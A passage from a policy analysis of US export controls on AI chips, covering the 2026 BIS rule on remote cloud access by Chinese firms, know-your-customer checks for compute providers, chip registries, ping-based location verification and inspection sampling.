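Data centres gain and lose customers long after their chips arrive. If one later begins providing more than the threshold to restricted companies, the new end use counts as a transfer even though no chip has moved. Its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster note that this requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, including a firm that took no part in the original purchase.

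This puts the duty on the firm most likely to know the facts. NVIDIA might never hear that the Singaporean company had expanded from 700 chips to 800, but the Japanese operator would have to sign the contract for the extra chips. Many cloud providers let customers add machines through a website in a few minutes, so a careful operator would build the limit into its software rather than rely on sales staff to enforce it.

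A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies before the rule is a harder case, because its use has not changed. BIS gave such operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they wanted to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Since licensing can take 90 days even when the application is complete, an operator would have had to apply on the first day to be confident of an answer in time.

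The threat of future restrictions will worry an operator that plans to expand more than one that already has all the chips it wants, though the latter will eventually need replacements. The rule gives simpler relief for chips already in transit on 19 November. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis's work, gives 21 December as the last day for completing those shipments.

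Morrison Foerster also object to BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese customers, calling them "significant but contestable". Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have a strong argument that renting out compute was lawful at the time. Penalising them now would also make companies less willing to trust BIS's advice, which would harm BIS because it depends on companies asking before they ship.

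### The five-country requirement

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. So a Singaporean operator serving only local banks needs a licence before it can receive its chips, while the Japanese operator in the example needs one only once its rentals to restricted companies exceed the threshold. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

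BIS chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) offers some support from trade statistics. It calculates that servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian data cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server, which suggests that many are AI machines on their way to China. The customs category also includes uncontrolled servers, so the average gives a clue to what the shipments contain but not a count of diverted chips. This evidence also concerns physical smuggling, which a limit on cloud rentals would do little to stop, so it makes sense for BIS to have a second control aimed at the destination.

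Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American-owned companies must file monthly reports to keep their exemption from this requirement. They are still subject to the data-centre control, so an American cloud company in Malaysia could receive chips for its other customers but would have to monitor how much it rented to Chinese ones.

BIS can fine an American parent company if the chips disappear, so it is reasonable to treat these companies differently. The exemption also gives them a commercial advantage, because they can start installing machines while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. That may lead the five governments to complain, or to help their own companies look elsewhere for chips.

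BIS needs those governments' help because it can't easily inspect data centres in their territory. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licensing requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. BIS could also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List. These threats give a government some reason to investigate a suspicious data centre, but they could also make it reluctant to admit what it finds.

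### How the government, sellers and lenders responded

The administration presents the rule as closing a loophole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to bring protections for remote access into line with those for physical shipments. It also says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS staff will still have to interpret the rule and decide licence applications.

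The Commerce Department was under political pressure to act. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported before the release that the rule could help the department answer its critics. China has threatened countermeasures.

NVIDIA had already set its own limit. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported in early November that NVIDIA was requiring foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, describes the limit as a share of the provider's chips. By Stan's description, an operator with 10,000 H200s could rent up to 5,000 to Chinese companies. If those 5,000 were all in one data centre, that would be more than six times what the new rule allows without a licence.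 An operator with 1,000 H200s could rent 500 to Chinese companies, well below the legal threshold.

After the rule took effect, companies that sell NVIDIA chips told neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI compute) that they would not supply chips if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies, according to two people who spoke to CNBC. The rule doesn't require this. The Japanese operator could lawfully rent 757 H200s to its Singaporean customer, but might then find no one willing to sell it more chips.

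A chip seller that forbids a data centre operator from serving any Chinese customers is overcomplying, but understandably. The seller can't see the operator's later contracts and may struggle to work out whether two sites are linked, but it can write a complete ban into the sales contract and check it with one question. The ban harms, among others, Chinese companies that need a few dozen chips for ordinary work and the operators that would have served them.

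Other firms also pulled back. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that NVIDIA had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. The server makers Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders, and banks paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of that business may resume once BIS starts granting licences.

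Sellers have put thousands of NVIDIA B300s, successors to the B200, on the market. Many were meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian operators are looking for American customers instead, and Stan reports that B300 rental prices have fallen by about 7 percent in a month. Lawful customers elsewhere may therefore get cheaper compute, at least for a while, but one month of prices is too little to show how much of the fall is due to the rule.

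### Why the duty attaches to the chip

Legally, BIS still controls the export or transfer of the chip, but it now also asks what the data centre will do with it. AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is a convenient summary but broader than what BIS has done. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule substantially narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without completely overturning it.

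BIS used this method because its existing powers depend on an export or transfer. Those powers also help BIS regulate foreign operators. A data centre operator in Japan may have no American owner, staff or bank account, but its NVIDIA chips remain subject to US rules, and it will probably want to buy more.

The disadvantage is that BIS can restrict the service only if it can identify an event involving the chip. This makes existing rentals difficult to regulate and is why the rule needs a separate provision for changes in use. It also leaves a large gap in the United States, since domestic sales are not exports. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. It is odd for US law to require a licence for a large rental in Osaka but not for the same rental in Virginia, where American officials could inspect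 the machines much more easily.

A duty attached to the service would require a cloud provider to get permission before renting chips to a restricted customer, wherever the chips were and whenever the provider had bought them. The authority could also add up one customer's rentals across providers. But it would have much less leverage over a foreign provider if the duty had no connection to the supply of chips, so a good law would probably attach duties to both.

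### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make this possible. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control remote access directly, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by 4 December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending legislation.

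The Act would give BIS clearer authority to require licences for rentals from data centres in the United States, and for existing services whose chips and customers had not changed. BIS would still have to write a rule specifying which customers needed a licence, how much compute they could rent without one and what providers had to check.

The bill is about access by foreigners, so it would not let BIS cut off an American developer that rented chips at home.

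## Identifying cloud customers

A limit on renting chips to Chinese-owned companies only works if cloud providers know which customers are Chinese-owned. The Japanese operator with sites in Osaka and Fukuoka had to restrict its Singaporean customer because of a parent company in China. A provider can't identify the parent from an order for 800 chips, so someone has to ask who it is and check the answer.

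Banks have had to identify their customers for decades under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending these rules to firms that rent out large amounts of compute. When a customer's use exceeded a set amount of computation, the provider would have to investigate the customer, keep records and report high-risk cases to the US government. Egan and Heim preferred this to banning Chinese companies from American clouds, because they thought a ban would take business from American providers and push China to find compute elsewhere.

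### Checking one customer

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks an American cloud provider for 2,000 H100s for six months. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the provider would first collect the company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and compare them with government registries. A shell company can easily pass this check because it is legally registered.

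The provider would then identify the company's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. Under the proposal, the provider would collect each owner's aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. The 25 percent threshold only determines whom the provider must identify, so it can be lower than the 50 percent threshold used to determine whether a company is restricted. If five people each owned 20 percent, none would reach the 25 percent threshold, and the provider would have to work out which of them exercised substantial control.

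Next, the provider would ask what the chips are for, whether the company will sublet them, and where the money comes from. At $2 per chip per hour, the rental costs about $17.5 million, a surprising sum for a company formed last month. The provider can't easily verify the stated purpose, but it can later compare that purpose with what the customer does.

Screening means comparing all these names with the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions list. Egan and Heim also suggest looking for warning signs, such as internet addresses in a country of concern, large data transfers to or from such a country, or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. A warning sign would lead to a report, but not automatically to a refusal.

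After the rental begins, the provider would watch for new owners, larger orders and use that doesn't fit the stated purpose. If the customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut it off. The government could also order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that had broken the rules.

### What a provider can see without reading code

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give cloud providers four roles in regulating AI:

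- **Securing** means protecting customers' models and data from theft. This matters for compute restrictions because a company that steals a finished model no longer needs the compute to train it.
- **Record keeping** means storing information about who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a model back to its developer.
- **Verifying** means checking that customers are who they say they are and are doing what they said they would do.
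- **Enforcing** means limiting or ending a customer's access.

Heim and colleagues treat verification and enforcement as separate. A government might order a suspension because of intelligence the provider has never seen, and a provider might report a violation that leads to a fine while the rental continues.

Providers already collect much of the information they would need, mostly to send bills and keep the machines running. They normally can't read a customer's code or data, and customers would object if they could. The table summarises what Heim and colleagues found about each kind of information:

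| Information | What it helps to show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the chips are training a model or serving users | Partly, but the work would probably slow down |
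| How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, in more detail | Partly, but the work would probably slow down |
| Code, training data, model settings | Exactly what the customer is doing | The provider doesn't normally see it |

A provider can therefore be much surer of how much compute a customer used than of who the customer is.

The bill alone gives an upper limit on computation. At full 16-bit speed, 2,000 H100s perform

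$$2{,}000 \times 989.5 \times 10^{12} \times 86{,}400 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{23}$$

operations a day, so the Singaporean company would need at least 58 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, it would need 146 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If the provider assumed full speed, those warnings would come on about days 29 and 47, leaving time to finish the checks.

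Total compute use doesn't show whether a customer trained one large model or fifty small ones. But large training runs follow a pattern in which thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks, exchange data with each other in regular ways and send little to the internet. A service that answers users' questions has much more outside traffic. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often already collected this kind of information.

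Researchers have trained software to recognise AI workloads from such measurements. One such program distinguished ten kinds of model with 95 percent accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues doubt that the software would be as accurate in real data centres, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of machine, and nobody was trying to hide anything. They also think even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

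These measurements could still help operators check claims to the exemption for recommender systems in the November 2026 rule. If a customer said it was ranking products for an online shop, but its 800 chips ran at a constant rate for two months with almost no outside traffic, the operator would have good reason to ask questions, though it couldn't prove what the customer was training.

### False alarms and the need for a threshold

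Restricted companies are rare among cloud customers, so even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if a provider applies it to everyone. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, 20 of which secretly belong to restricted companies. Its check catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest customers. Now suppose that all 20 are among the provider's 500 largest customers, and it checks only those:

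| | All accounts | Large customers only |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 100,000 | 500 |
| Restricted companies flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Honest customers flagged | about 1,000 | about 5 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 1.8% | 78% |

If each alert takes two days to investigate, about nine people would need a year to get through the 1,018 alerts from checking everyone, while one person would need just over two months for the 23 alerts from large customers. If the false-alarm rate were 5 percent, checking everyone would flag about 5,000 honest customers, compared with 24 if only large customers were checked.

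The threshold only helps if restricted companies are large customers. If half of the 20 split their rentals among small accounts, the provider would never examine those 10 and would catch about 9 of the rest. Egan and Heim expect few customers to be near the line, because training a leading model takes vastly more compute than most business uses. Customers also usually negotiate rentals of that size with a sales team, which can ask the questions.

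Egan and Heim proposed setting the threshold around the compute used for the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached it at the time. They expected training compute to keep doubling every six to twelve months, which would make the largest runs 8 to 64 times bigger after three years. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more customers. But developers learn to train equally good models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Egan and Heim wanted the government to review it regularly with the industry.

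### The rule proposed in January 2024

The US government's main attempt at a cloud KYC rule had no size threshold for its identity checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to verify every foreign customer, even one using a free trial. Its original purpose was to stop foreign hackers, who need very little compute, from renting American servers under false names.

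Each provider would have needed a written programme for collecting customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and for identifying beneficial owners using the same 25 percent test. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. Providers would have kept the records for two years after an account was closed or last used, and told the Commerce Department each year how many foreign customers they had failed to verify.

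A provider could have let a customer start work before verification was complete, perhaps with limited access, but it would have needed rules for when to close the account. It could also have avoided the identification requirements by persuading the Commerce Secretary that it had a good programme for preventing abuse.

BIS estimated that a provider would spend an average of 20 minutes identifying and verifying a customer and recording the result. That may be enough time to check a passport and a payment card, but not to trace the Singaporean company through several holding companies. BIS expected the rule to affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and to cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knew how many companies resold cloud services. BIS assumed there were no domestic resellers for the low estimates and counted every American telecommunications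 reseller for the high ones.

A separate part of the proposal would have required providers to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS would have defined such models later. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, urged BIS to go ahead with customer identification alone and to explain more clearly what risk the AI reports were meant to address.

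The two parts rested on different presidential orders. President Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021, and President Biden added the AI reports in 2023. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the AI reports lost their legal basis. A 2026 Federal Register notice extends by a year the national emergency on which the 2021 order relies, so BIS could still issue the identity rule. It has not done so, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not final.

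BIS tried a different approach in its diffusion framework of January 2025. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces the framework's warning to cloud providers about helping companies from outside a group of favoured countries to train certain advanced models. If such a company later sent the model's weights abroad without a required licence, the provider might have aided a violation. The warning would have given providers a reason to investigate these customers, but BIS dropped it with the rest of the framework.

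Even if BIS had finished the 2024 rule, the rule would have done little about domestic developers that broke safety rules, because it exempted accounts owned entirely by Americans once the provider had verified their ownership. Heim and colleagues recommend also keeping records on domestic customers that use enough compute to train a leading model. They would also cover companies that train models in their own data centres. These companies would be checking themselves, so an outside party would need to audit their records.

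### What banks and shell companies show

Besides identifying their customers' owners, American banks must investigate risky customers more closely and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, a Treasury agency. Egan and Heim write that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

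The system is now expensive. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022, while FinCEN's budget for 2024 was $229 million. A compute scheme would cost far less, since it would cover a few large providers and their biggest customers. But cloud providers would have much the same difficulty as banks in finding out who is behind a company.

In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that form companies for clients find out who those clients are, as international standards say they should. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent did not ask for any identity documents.

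The researchers randomly varied what the emails said. Mentioning the international rules did not make firms more likely to ask for identification, even when the email also mentioned penalties. Offering extra money to avoid the rules made them much less likely to ask. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

The emails covered only the start of a sale, and some of these firms might have asked for documents later. A cloud provider negotiating a $17.5 million contract also has more to lose than a firm selling a company for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. But the result for extra payments is worrying, because restricted companies are often willing to pay more for compute. The findings also mean that a provider shouldn't treat a certificate of incorporation as evidence that anyone has checked the owners. An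 authority could run the same experiment on cloud providers by sending them inquiries from invented customers and counting how many providers ask the right questions.

Egan and Heim hoped that a new American register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would make shell companies easier to trace. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the register would not help a provider identify the owner of a Delaware shell company.

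### Why heavy fines can produce useless reports

Penalties can get providers to report suspicious customers, but large penalties may lead them to report nearly everyone. Előd Takáts made this argument about banks in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A bank pays a fine if it fails to report money laundering, but little or nothing if it reports an innocent customer. As fines rise, the bank reports transactions that are less and less suspicious, and investigators find it harder to tell which reports matter. Takáts found the available evidence consistent with this argument.

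A simplified version shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a provider thinks there is a probability $q$ that a customer is restricted. Filing a report costs $c$, and the provider pays a fine $F$ if it fails to report a customer that turns out to be restricted. It saves money by reporting whenever

$$q \times F > c$$

If a report costs $1,000 and the fine is $1 million, the provider reports any customer with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being restricted. If the fine is $10 million, the cut-off falls to 0.01 percent. In the example with 100,000 accounts, a randomly chosen customer has a 0.02 percent chance of being restricted, so the provider would report even a customer it knew nothing about.

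Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. With a $10 million fine, a fee of $50,000 would raise the cut-off to about 0.5 percent. However, a small provider might then not report a customer it had good reason to suspect. A compute threshold avoids some of this problem, because investigators could read a report on each of 500 large customers. Fining providers mainly for skipping specified checks would also help, as it would with chip sellers.

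### Resellers and divided orders

A reseller rents compute from a cloud provider and rents it out again. The provider can mistake a reseller with fifty small customers for one large AI developer. It can also mistake a large developer that buys through five resellers for five medium-sized businesses.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have treated American resellers as providers, with the same duties, and let them adopt their supplier's identification programme. American providers would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers identified customers. If a provider knew that a foreign reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. This is a strong threat if the reseller has only one supplier. But the provider would have had to judge the reseller mostly by its written programme and annual certification, and BIS could not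 estimate how many foreign resellers there were.

A restricted company can also divide its work among unconnected providers. Bank customers do something similar, called structuring, when they split large sums of cash across several days or accounts to avoid the reports that banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Congress made structuring a crime, but the law helps prosecutors only after someone has linked the transactions.

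Cloud providers could find the pieces by comparing customers, but competitors that exchange customer information risk breaking antitrust law. Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance, and noted that the antitrust authorities had said properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to cause problems. American banks have a clearer legal basis, since the Patriot Act protects them from liability for sharing information about suspected money laundering if they meet its conditions.

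Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, would let two providers find the customers they had in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. The 2024 proposal would have encouraged such methods by counting membership of an information-sharing group in favour of a provider seeking an exemption. But the method only finds matching entries. If a restricted company uses a different shell company and a different hired director at each provider, there may be nothing to match except a shared source of payment, which a careful company would also disguise.

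Alternatively, each provider could report its larger customers to the authority, which would add up each customer's use across providers. If providers reported anyone who used more than a tenth of the threshold, a company would need more than ten providers to exceed the threshold without appearing in any report. Managing that many accounts under false names would be expensive, but the authority would have more reports to read.

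### Customers who look for the laxest provider

A restricted company needs to fool only one provider. If every provider independently caught 90 percent of restricted applicants, a company that applied to ten of them would have a 65 percent chance of getting past at least one. In practice the checks would not be fully independent, because a forged document good enough for one provider might satisfy them all. On the other hand, an applicant can learn from each refusal and improve its application. Providers could reduce this risk by sharing the names of applicants they had refused, but any mistake would then spread to the whole industry.

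Restricted companies will go first to a provider known to ask fewer questions, and honest customers who value their privacy or dislike paperwork may do the same, so stricter providers lose business. The 2024 proposal could have created this problem within a single company, because it did not treat foreign subsidiaries of American providers as American. A customer that failed the checks in Virginia might have applied to the same company's Irish subsidiary, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller.

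The proposal would also have let the Commerce Secretary restrict or ban accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers from countries where hackers often used American clouds. Some companies warned that this would drive foreign customers to providers based elsewhere. Egan and Heim also worried that American rules alone would eventually push business towards countries with weaker rules. They recommended an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for banks and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. Banks then examine customers from those countries more closely.

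Egan and Heim would start with diplomacy, but note that the United States could also refuse to supply chips to countries or companies that do not join. This threat should work on a Malaysian or Irish provider that needs NVIDIA's next chips. It would not stop a Chinese company from renting Chinese-made chips at home, although those are slower and in short supply. An American developer barred for breaking safety rules could also look for a provider abroad, and would pass any check designed only to find Chinese owners.

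## Tracking and inspecting chips after sale

A cloud provider that checks every customer could itself be a front that has already resold half its servers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

A chip registry records who holds each controlled chip and where, and holders update it at every transfer. Inspectors and remote location checks can then check the record. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for hidden data centres, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run across many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts,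 or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. They also found that seven of the eight proposals they compared for international AI agreements included a registry of chip locations.

### What the registry would record

A useful registry entry would give the chip's serial number, model and TPP, its server, its legal holder and beneficial owner, and the address of the building. The chip designer could make the first entry at the packaging stage, before the chips disperse. A number printed on a case is easy to copy, so the registry should also record any identity built into the chip. NVIDIA's newer data-centre chips each have a secret key that can be used to verify the chip's identity.

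Suppose a Malaysian operator sells 50 eight-chip servers to a company in Thailand. Both companies should have to report the same 400 serial numbers, because a seller reporting alone could name a buyer that doesn't exist, and a restricted buyer would stay silent if only buyers had to report. The seller should remain responsible for the chips until the buyer confirms it has them. The sale is also a re-export that needs a licence under the November 2026 rule, so the authority could check the buyer and update the registry in one step. The buyer could avoid these requirements by purchasing the Malaysian company instead of its servers, unless chip holders also had to report changes in their own ownership.

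Repairs would generate a large share of the registry's entries. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 model, Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a site of the same size would have about 1,000 a year. Not every fault means a replacement, but a registry that ignored repairs would soon be wrong about hundreds of chips at a large site. It would also let diverters report working chips as broken and ship them elsewhere. The repair centre should confirm each serial number when a chip arrives, and again when it sends back the chip or a substitute.

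The registry would also need proof that a chip had been scrapped before removing it. If an owner's word were enough, diverters would falsely report many chips as scrapped. A registered recycler could confirm the destruction, and a refundable deposit would give the owner a reason to hand the chip in.

When an operator goes bankrupt, a trustee or a lender takes control of the chips and wants to sell them quickly to the highest bidder, who may be a restricted buyer. The people who ran the company may have left, and a fine against the company would mostly come out of its creditors' money. The law should therefore make the trustee or lender the responsible holder from the day it takes control, and require it to clear the buyer before the sale. Creditors would recover somewhat less, because the highest bidder might not be eligible.

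### Lessons from cars, aircraft and lenders

Governments already keep registers of expensive things that people resell. In Britain, someone who sells a car without telling the vehicle licensing agency can be fined up to £1,000. They may also keep receiving the new owner's speeding and parking tickets, which is probably a stronger incentive to report the sale than the fine.

Under American law, until the buyer of an aircraft files the sale with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the sale generally binds only the seller, the seller's heirs and people who actually know about it. If the seller sells the same plane again to someone who doesn't know about the first sale, and that person files first, the first buyer may lose the plane.

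A similar rule for chips would encourage honest buyers to register, but it would not deter a smuggler's customer in Shenzhen, who has no plans to prove ownership in an American court. The British approach is more useful against diversion because it keeps the last registered holder responsible for any chip it can't present for inspection. New holders, like new dealers, might have to post a bond or start with small quantities in case they are shell companies.

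Registers also go out of date. In 2010 the FAA estimated that about a third of its 357,000 aircraft records were inaccurate, and it began requiring owners to renew their registrations. Aircraft last for decades, and owners now renew every seven years. A chip may be obsolete within seven years, so its holder should confirm its register entry at least once a year.

Lenders also keep records. A lender that takes chips as security for a loan in the United States normally files a public notice, called a financing statement, in the borrower's home state. The notice gives the lender priority over most later creditors and usually lets the lender reclaim chips that the borrower sells without permission, unless the buyer bought them from a dealer in the ordinary course of business. In 2023, the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100s.

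These notices would make a poor chip registry because states index them by the borrower's name, and a notice may describe the collateral only as "all equipment". A buyer can't look up a used server's serial number to see whether a bank has a claim on it. Aircraft lenders have a better system under the Cape Town Convention, a treaty whose international registry lists claims on aircraft and large engines by serial number.

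A chip registry could list lenders' claims in the same way. Banks would then refuse to lend against unregistered chips, and second-hand buyers would check the registry to protect themselves. This would help keep borrowers' records accurate, but not those of buyers who pay cash. A lender cares mainly that the chips exist and that someone is paying to use them, so it may not mind if that customer is a restricted company, unless the government could seize the chips as a result.

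### Checking location from a distance

A registry records where the holder says a chip is, and location verification checks that claim by technical means. American officials have already used a simple version for goods in transit, secretly putting tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker can expose a smuggling route, but it is much less useful once the buyer has unpacked the chips.

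Researchers at CSET examined five ways to check chips after delivery: visiting the site, having the holder mail chips in, inspecting by video, using the holder's inventory software, and pinging the chip so that it helps to locate itself. They looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

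In a ping-based check, a trusted computer called a landmark sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of the speed of light. If the reply takes $t$ seconds, the chip can be no further away than

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2} \times t \times 200{,}000 \text{ km}$$

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. It is therefore not in China, because a reply from the large Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 20 milliseconds. Several landmarks can narrow the area further, because the chip must lie inside the circle around each one.

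*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested whether a chip's location can be checked remotely, using rented machines. The researchers used 169 internet measurement devices around the world to locate an NVIDIA B200, and discarded one whose reading was physically impossible. The other 168 placed the chip within 44 kilometres of the data centre where its provider said it was. An older V100 was placed within 270 kilometres of its declared site, because the nearest useful landmark was further away. In both tests, the measurements ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried.

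In an earlier test, Alpay and Alpay measured from a rented machine in Sofia to 48 distant landmarks, of which 30 replied. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and the test could not rule out Reykjavik. The result depends heavily on the landmarks, so an authority would need trusted ones close to where it expects chips to be. It would also have trouble near borders, since an error of 270 kilometres could make a chip in Hanoi appear to be in China.

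A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply proves very little, since networks are sometimes congested and a dishonest holder can add delay. A holder can therefore hide a chip's location more easily than make a distant chip appear close. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to deceive.

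The main way to fake a nearby location is to have another machine in the right place answer for the missing chip. Preventing this requires a reply that proves which chip produced it. A secret key inside the chip can provide that proof, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could imitate the chip from anywhere. Alpay and Alpay propose a physical fingerprint based on tiny differences in how quickly parts of a chip reach its memory. Their test distinguished two chips with perfect accuracy, but the chips were different products. The authority would have to distinguish thousands of chips of the same model, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research to argue that the fingerprint could do this.

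A holder can also switch the chip off or block the messages. The authority then knows only that the chip has stopped responding, which also happens during repairs, power cuts and software updates. If compliant holders had a million chips and 1 percent were offline during a check, the authority would have to account for 10,000 unresponsive chips. It could give holders a few days to restore contact, then send an inspector if they don't.

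Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore has the same location whether it serves an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks therefore can't enforce a limit on cloud rentals, but they can still find a server that has left Singapore for Shenzhen. The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, but export enforcement doesn't need it. A check every week or month would reveal most missing servers.

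### How many chips an inspector needs to check

An inspector who visits a data centre can't usually examine every chip, and doesn't need to. If a share $d$ of the registered chips is missing and the inspector checks $n$ chips at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is about

$$P = 1 - (1 - d)^n$$

Each check finds the chip in place with probability $1 - d$, so $(1 - d)^n$ is the chance that all $n$ checks do. With 1 percent missing, 300 checks give

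$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

The number of checks needed for the same confidence depends mainly on the share missing:

| Share of chips missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At large sites, the number of checks needed barely depends on the number of chips. About 300 checks are enough for either 10,000 or 100,000 chips, so inspection costs much less per chip at larger sites. At small sites, the formula slightly understates the chance of finding a missing chip, because inspectors don't check the same chip twice. If 10 of 1,000 chips are missing, 300 checks have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one.

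The formula assumes that the inspector picks each chip independently, but chips come in servers. An inspector might open 38 eight-chip servers and count that as about 300 checks. If the operator has sold whole servers, the eight chips in a server are either all present or all gone, so the inspector has made only 38 independent checks. With 1 percent of the servers missing, the chance of detecting that any are missing is only about 32 percent. The inspector should therefore draw 300 serial numbers at random from the registry and look for each chip, wherever it is in the building.

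The registry has to come before inspections because an inspector without a list of chips can count the servers in a room but can't tell whether there used to be more. The operator could also choose which rooms to show. A registry lets the inspector choose a sample of chips that the operator then has to produce. Each chip should also authenticate itself or run a short test, because an empty case with the right label would pass a quick look.

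Inspections should also be unannounced. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so with notice, a small crew could bring in ten borrowed servers in a day to replace missing ones. Serial numbers make borrowing harder, but an operator with two sites and one set of registered servers could still move them between sites ahead of the inspector. Visiting both sites on the same morning would expose this. Surprise visits require a right of entry, which the authority can write into the export licence or the sales contract before the chips leave.

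### Inspecting past offenders more often

An authority with few inspectors can use them more effectively by taking each site's compliance record into account. Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) set out to explain why most American factories seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though officials seldom inspected them and rarely fined the violators they found.

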